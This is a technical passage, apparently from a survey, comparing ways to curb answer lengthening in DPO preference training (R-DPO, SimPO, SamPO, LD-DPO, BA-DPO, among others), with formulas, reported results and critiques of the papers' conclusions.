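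The length penalty has a minus sign in the objective and a plus sign in the loss, so it is easy to copy wrongly. The plus sign in the loss is correct because it lets the length term account for part of the labeller's preference for a longer answer, so the model doesn't have to learn that part. A minus sign there would make the model wordier.

R-DPO changes the gradient weight of a pair to β·σ(−m − α(|y_c| − |y_r|)). At the first training step m is zero, so plain DPO gives every pair a σ factor of 0.50. With α = 0.01, R-DPO lowers the factor to 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and raises it to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. With a difference of 300 tokens, the factors are 0.05 and 0.95, so the model at first learns very little from pairs whose chosen answer is much longer.

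The right α therefore depends on the lengths in the data. Consider again a model that can change only its chance of stopping, and write Δ for the chosen answer's length minus the rejected one's. At the first step, the push towards longer answers is proportional to the average of σ(−αΔ)·Δ, or roughly E[Δ]/2 − αE[Δ²]/4. It vanishes at

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}$$

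If the two lengths in a pair are independent, this gives about 0.0007 for HH and 0.014 for TL;DR. Park and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.05 when they compared answer lengths, which are 14 and 3.5 times as large. If the labels were the only cause of lengthening, penalties of this size should have made the models terser than the SFT model. In fact their answers were still slightly longer. So α₀ is a cheap place to start a search, and no more than that. (The paper's own values are no firmer a guide, since its win-rate experiments on TL;DR list 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 0.05.)

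Plain DPO with β = 0.5 keeps answers fairly short because it holds the model close to the reference model. In the main result, R-DPO with a smaller β gave answers of the same average length, and its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers was higher than plain DPO's by close to 20 points on HH and 15 on TL;DR. At the *same* β, the length penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. The penalty helps by letting the developer choose a small β without also getting long answers.

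On HH at β = 0.1, the penalised run's win rate also kept rising over two epochs, whereas plain DPO's peaked early. The penalised run finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40% of its divergence from the reference model, and answers little more than half as long. These results come from one small model, Pythia-2.8B, trained on human-labelled pairs and tested on 256 prompts with GPT-4 as judge.

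A developer can also apply the penalty earlier, to the score used to pick the pairs, as DICE does. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) does this in one version of its labelling score and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

### Averaging or sampling the tokens

R-DPO keeps DPO's sum over tokens and corrects for length afterwards. Length-normalised DPO replaces the sum with an average:

$$m_{\text{avg}} = \beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

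The final Tulu 3 recipe uses this preference loss. The average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so β has to be much larger to produce the same margins, unless the code rescales the average as Lu and colleagues do.

In the earlier example with negative log-ratios, summing gave a margin of −1.0 when the chosen answer was longer and 3.5 when it was shorter. With rescaled averages, the margin is 1.25 in both cases, so both pairs get the same weight.

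Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the labels' bias towards longer answers, though. In a model that can change only its chance of stopping, a pair changes that chance in proportion to 1/|y_c| − 1/|y_r|, so a longer chosen answer still makes the model less likely to stop. Length differences between short answers also have a much larger effect. A pair with answers of 10 and 20 tokens has 20 times the effect of a pair with answers of 200 and 400.

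Meng, Xia and Chen went further in SimPO (2024) and dropped the reference model. Their margin compares the average log-probabilities themselves and requires the chosen answer to lead by at least a set amount γ:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma$$

Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but the loss no longer measures how far the model has moved from where it started. In the trials by Lu and colleagues, SimPO's results varied widely. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, it cut answers from DPO's 422 tokens to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 31.3%. On Tulu2-13B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 15.0% to 7.8%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.6% before preference training to 29.6%. On HH, SimPO's answers shrank to 15 tokens. On TL;DR, some of its summaries were ungrammatical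 fragments, and it won a third of comparisons with the SFT model. Lu and colleagues kept nearly all training settings the same across methods, which may suit SimPO worse than the others.

Their own method, SamPO, samples tokens instead of averaging them. If the shorter answer has $T$ tokens, SamPO draws $T$ tokens at random from each answer and adds up only their log-ratios:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_c} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_r} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})}, \qquad |S_c| = |S_r| = T$$

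Averaged over the random draws, this margin equals the length-normalised margin multiplied by the shorter answer's length. SamPO is therefore similar to length-normalised DPO with added noise. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging hides the variation between tokens.

On Tulu2-13B, SamPO's answers averaged 339 tokens, against 372 for DPO and 283 for the averaged version. SamPO had the highest length-controlled win rate at 17.6%, against 15.0% for DPO and 14.5% for the averaged version. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SamPO's answers averaged 375 tokens and its length-controlled win rate was 32.0%. Thirty annotators also rated answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. They judged 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable and 72% of DPO's, but the paper gives no lengths for that comparison.

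SamPO doesn't always shorten answers. It cut them from 250 tokens to 113 on HH but lengthened them from 54 to 70 on TL;DR, possibly because DPO's sum can also limit length when log-ratios are positive, as in the earlier table of weights. SamPO removes that limit but doesn't correct the labels' bias towards longer answers.

### Discounting the extra tokens: LD-DPO

LD-DPO counts all tokens up to the length of the shorter answer and discounts the rest of the longer one. With $l$ for the shorter length and $d$ for the discount factor (the paper writes α), an answer's log-probability becomes

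$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le l} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + d \sum_{t > l} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At $d$ = 1 this is plain DPO, and at $d$ = 0 the extra tokens don't count at all. At $d$ = 0.5, a 400-token answer paired with a 100-token one counts as 250 tokens. The code must apply the same discount to the reference model so that the margin starts at zero. Otherwise, at β = 0.1, 300 extra tokens with log-probabilities of −1 each would add an implicit reward of 15 before any training, and the pair's weight would start near zero or near the maximum.

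The extra tokens contain part of what made the answer better, so discarding them completely isn't the best choice. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers became much shorter as $d$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and only a little shorter below that. Quality peaked at 0.5.

Liu and colleagues, who developed LD-DPO, compared it with the other methods on the six starting models described earlier. The table gives the change in answer length on AlpacaEval 2 relative to plain DPO, then the change in length-controlled win rate in points:

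| Starting model | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, SFT only | −26%, +0.9 | −8%, +0.6 | −3%, +2.1 | −22%, +3.7 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −5%, +0.8 | −3%, +0.9 | −1%, +0.6 | −8%, +2.7 |
| Llama3-8B, SFT only | −34%, −0.4 | −17%, −2.6 | −15%, +2.0 | −39%, +4.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | −19%, +0.9 | −5%, −1.1 | −6%, +0.6 | −22%, +3.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT only | −18%, −1.4 | −11%, +1.9 | −8%, +0.7 | −24%, +1.9 |
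| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | −16%, +3.2 | −2%, −0.5 | −9%, +1.4 | −19%, +5.3 |

LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's (rounded to 10–40% in the abstract), and its length-controlled win rate was the highest in every case. R-DPO shortened answers about as much but improved that win rate less. SimPO and SamPO had smaller effects on length.

The comparison favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten discount factors for it but only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. The R-DPO setting was strong. At α = 0.05, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a σ factor of 0.007. R-DPO therefore learned almost entirely from pairs with a shorter chosen answer, so it isn't surprising that its answers were shorter than the starting model's in five of the six cases. LD-DPO's were shorter in all six. To undo DPO's lengthening without making answers shorter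 than the starting model's, a developer would need weaker settings for both methods.

The paper calls UltraFeedback a human preference dataset, but GPT-4 scored its answers, so these results do apply to AI-labelled pairs.

### Fresh pairs labelled by a reward model

Length can grow faster when the model generates new training pairs from its own answers, since each round starts from a wordier model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested the R-DPO penalty in this setting in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on existing pairs ranked by GPT-4. In each of two more rounds, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one, and the latest model became the reference model for training. They applied the penalty, with α = 0.02, from round two.

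| | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Lengths appear to be in characters. The same leaderboard lists a length of 2,049 for answers from its baseline model, GPT-4 Preview (an early version of GPT-4 Turbo), while Hu and colleagues counted 364 words in the baseline's answers.

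This is the clearest demonstration of the length penalty with AI labels. Without the penalty, answers became four times as long as the starting model's, and the longest contained meaningless repetition. Adding it lowered the raw win rate by 7 points but raised every other quality measure in the table. Nearly all of the remaining growth in length, from 1,376 to 2,058, happened in round one, where the developers deliberately omitted the penalty because the leaderboard's top models wrote answers of about 2,000.

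Maths accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in round one, then fell to 66.4% and 65.8% in the penalised rounds. The penalty could have caused the drop, since a maths solution needs its intermediate steps. But training also switched in the same round to pairs that the model wrote itself and a reward model labelled, and the paper has no maths score for the run without a penalty.

### Estimating the labellers' bias: BA-DPO

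R-DPO's α is a guess about how much credit labellers give to length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, learn this amount during training. The developer names an attribute, such as being long, and the loss gains one parameter θ for the labellers' preference for it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m + \theta(\delta_c - \delta_r)\big)\big]$$

For length, δ is 1 if an answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair, and 0 otherwise. If labellers usually pick the longer answer, θ rises, and the model learns less from those pairs. Using a separate θ for each labeller made almost no difference to the trained model.

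Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone can't determine θ. If longer answers win more often, the labellers may be biased or the longer answers may be better, and both explanations fit the same labels. They start θ at zero and the model at the reference model, which leads training to a solution that attributes the shared preference mostly to bias. Every method in this section makes some version of this choice about how much of the preference to attribute to bias.

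They tested length on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons with about 31,000 individual judgments. The labels come from people, so the results may differ for a single AI judge whose bias is more consistent. Each figure is an average over three seeds:

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B: tokens | Held-out gap | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | +0.13 | 378 | +0.09 |
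| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | +0.02 | 344 | +0.03 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | +0.09 | 383 | +0.06 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO added to the small model's answers and 89% of what it added to the larger model's, while BA-DPO removed about half. SamPO made the small model's answers clearly longer than DPO did. On the larger model, the difference between SamPO and DPO is within the noise.

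The held-out gap measures how much better the model's implicit reward predicts human labels on pairs that differ in length than on other pairs. A positive gap suggests the model uses length to predict the labels. Ferrara and colleagues read R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that its model now prefers the shorter answer.

That reading doesn't follow from the gap alone. Suppose one answer in each pair is better by one point of reward, and labellers add one point for length. An implicit reward that ignores length matches the labels on 73% of pairs of similar length. Where the lengths differ, it matches 88% of the time if the longer answer is better and 50% if the shorter one is. If both cases are equally common, the average is 69%, so the gap is 0.69 − 0.73 = −0.04, the same as R-DPO's. A small negative gap could therefore mean that the model has become neutral about length. R-DPO's answers were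 also still slightly longer than the reference model's.

At a stronger setting of α = 0.02, R-DPO overcorrected, and its answers on this data collapsed to 138 tokens. The same α worked in the iterative trial, so a value that works in one project can fail badly in another.

BA-DPO's shared θ doesn't need annotator identities, so it should also work with one AI judge, though Ferrara and colleagues didn't test that for length. They suggest estimating the bias from a small set of unbiased judgments, and the earlier audit could provide a rough estimate. In that audit, the judge picked the longer answer 64% of the time and people 58%, a difference of 0.25 in log-odds. A developer could fix θ near 0.25 instead of learning it, which would keep the part of the preference for longer answers that people share.

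### When one bias replaces another

In the collapsed R-DPO run, the length-adjusted share of answers with markdown formatting was 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the reference model and 0.62 for DPO. Labellers had favoured markdown about as strongly as length, and penalising length seems to have led the model to use more formatting instead.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is a general risk. Features such as length, confident wording and flattery are correlated in the data, so suppressing one can increase the benefit of another. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran four seeds for each penalty.

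| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the penalty, answers became 17% shorter, and the model became more confident and much less accurate. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage. Sycophancy showed no reliable change either. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both to change.

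The cause within the model is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation moved from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the model dropped hedges and intermediate reasoning to save tokens, which directly reduced its accuracy. Either way, the result is equally bad for a developer. The experiment used reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty in the reward, so it shows that the danger is real but doesn't show how often R-DPO or SamPO would cause it.

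They also applied a published method that corrects reward scores for length to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction. Preference pairs compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one to check when labelling pairs with a reward model.

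They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the model writes after training. None of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. They advise measuring length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness on the trained model's own answers, and repeating the test with a second starting model. For DPO, it makes sense to measure the amount of formatting too, given the markdown result.

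### The methods side by side

| Method | What it acts on | Extra setting | Answer length relative to DPO | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss | Probability of the target texts | λ and the choice of targets | 10–17% shorter on UltraFeedback | Can't fix targets that are too long; can weaken preference learning |
| R-DPO | Margin, by difference in length | α | 5–34% shorter on UltraFeedback and MultiPref | Answers collapse if α is too large |
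| SimPO | Average log-probability, without a reference model | γ, and a new β | 2–17% shorter on UltraFeedback | 15-token answers on HH; poor maths on Tulu2-13B |
| Length-normalised DPO | Average log-ratio | A rescaled β | 24% shorter in one run | A lean in the labels remains |
| SamPO | Equal numbers of sampled tokens | None | 1–15% shorter on UltraFeedback | Longer answers on TL;DR and in a small model on MultiPref |
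| LD-DPO | Tokens beyond the shorter answer's length | Discount $d$ | 8–39% shorter on UltraFeedback | Answers shorter than the starting model's |
| Iterative R-DPO | As R-DPO, with new pairs each round | α for each round | About 63% shorter after three rounds | Maths fell in the penalised rounds |
| BA-DPO | A learned offset for long answers | The attribute, and a target rate if wanted | 9–11% shorter on MultiPref | Leaves biases that the developer didn't name |

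The percentages come from different models and datasets, so they don't rank the methods. They also say nothing about how much shortening was right.

### Supervised loss, direct control or both

Lu and colleagues tested the supervised loss and several direct controls on the same models and data, so their results are the best available comparison. They label R-DPO "Length-normed DPO" in their tables, although it doesn't average anything. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

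| Method | Tulu2-13B: tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Llama3-8B-Instruct: tokens | Length-controlled win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% | 51.8 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 308 | 13.5% | 380 | 20.6% | 65.8 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% | 46.8 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% | 60.4 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% | 57.0 |

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, all four alternatives to DPO gave answers of nearly the same length, between 375 and 380 tokens. The supervised loss had the lowest length-controlled win rate of the four, 7 points below R-DPO and 11 below SamPO, but by far the best IFEval score. On Tulu2-13B, R-DPO and the supervised loss had the same win rate, but R-DPO's answers were 58 tokens shorter.

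For a strong chat model, a direct control looks like the more efficient way to shorten answers, while the supervised loss looks more useful for preserving the model's ability to follow precise instructions. However, SamPO's developers ran these tests themselves, mostly with single runs, and used only one weight for the supervised loss. Not all the figures are reliable, either. On HH, the paper reports an average of 246.28 tokens for R-DPO, barely below DPO's 250.07, although Park and colleagues found that R-DPO's penalty controlled length well on the same model and dataset. Another method in the table also has an average of 246.28, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

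A supervised loss is enough on its own when its targets are about the right length and DPO's answers are longer. If a moderate λ brings the answers most of the way to that length without lowering the length-controlled win rate, there is little reason to add another setting. The case for using a supervised loss alone is strongest for models that have partly lost the ability to stop, such as Pythia-2.8B on HH.

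Direct control becomes necessary when the chosen answers are too long, or when λ has to be so large that the model stops learning from the pairs. If the audit found that the labels favour longer answers, the developer needs balanced pairs or a small penalty such as R-DPO's, because averaging would leave that bias in place. If the pairs are balanced but the margins still depend on length, averaging the log-ratios corrects the cause directly and adds no new trade-off between length and quality. Tasks that need long solutions should probably be exempt from any length penalty, because maths accuracy fell in the iterative trial.

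The length penalty and the supervised loss can also work against each other. Suppose R-DPO with β = 0.1 and α = 0.01 is combined with a summed supervised loss with λ = 0.005. At the first step, the DPO push is 0.027 for a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.073 for a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter. The supervised push on the chosen answer is 0.005 in both, which is 19% of the DPO push in the first pair and 7% in the second. The supervised loss therefore has more relative influence on the pairs whose effect the penalty is meant to reduce. Developers can avoid this by applying the supervised loss only to chosen answers of acceptable length, or to separate demonstrations.

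Some recipes combine a supervised loss with a direct length control, such as the one for Qwen3.5-4B in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, but every run in that paper used both. Lu and colleagues tested the supervised loss and the direct controls only separately. A proper test needs four runs from the same starting model: plain DPO, DPO with the supervised loss, DPO with a direct length control, and DPO with both. It should compare answer quality at matched lengths, because the combined run could otherwise look better or worse simply for having the shortest answers.
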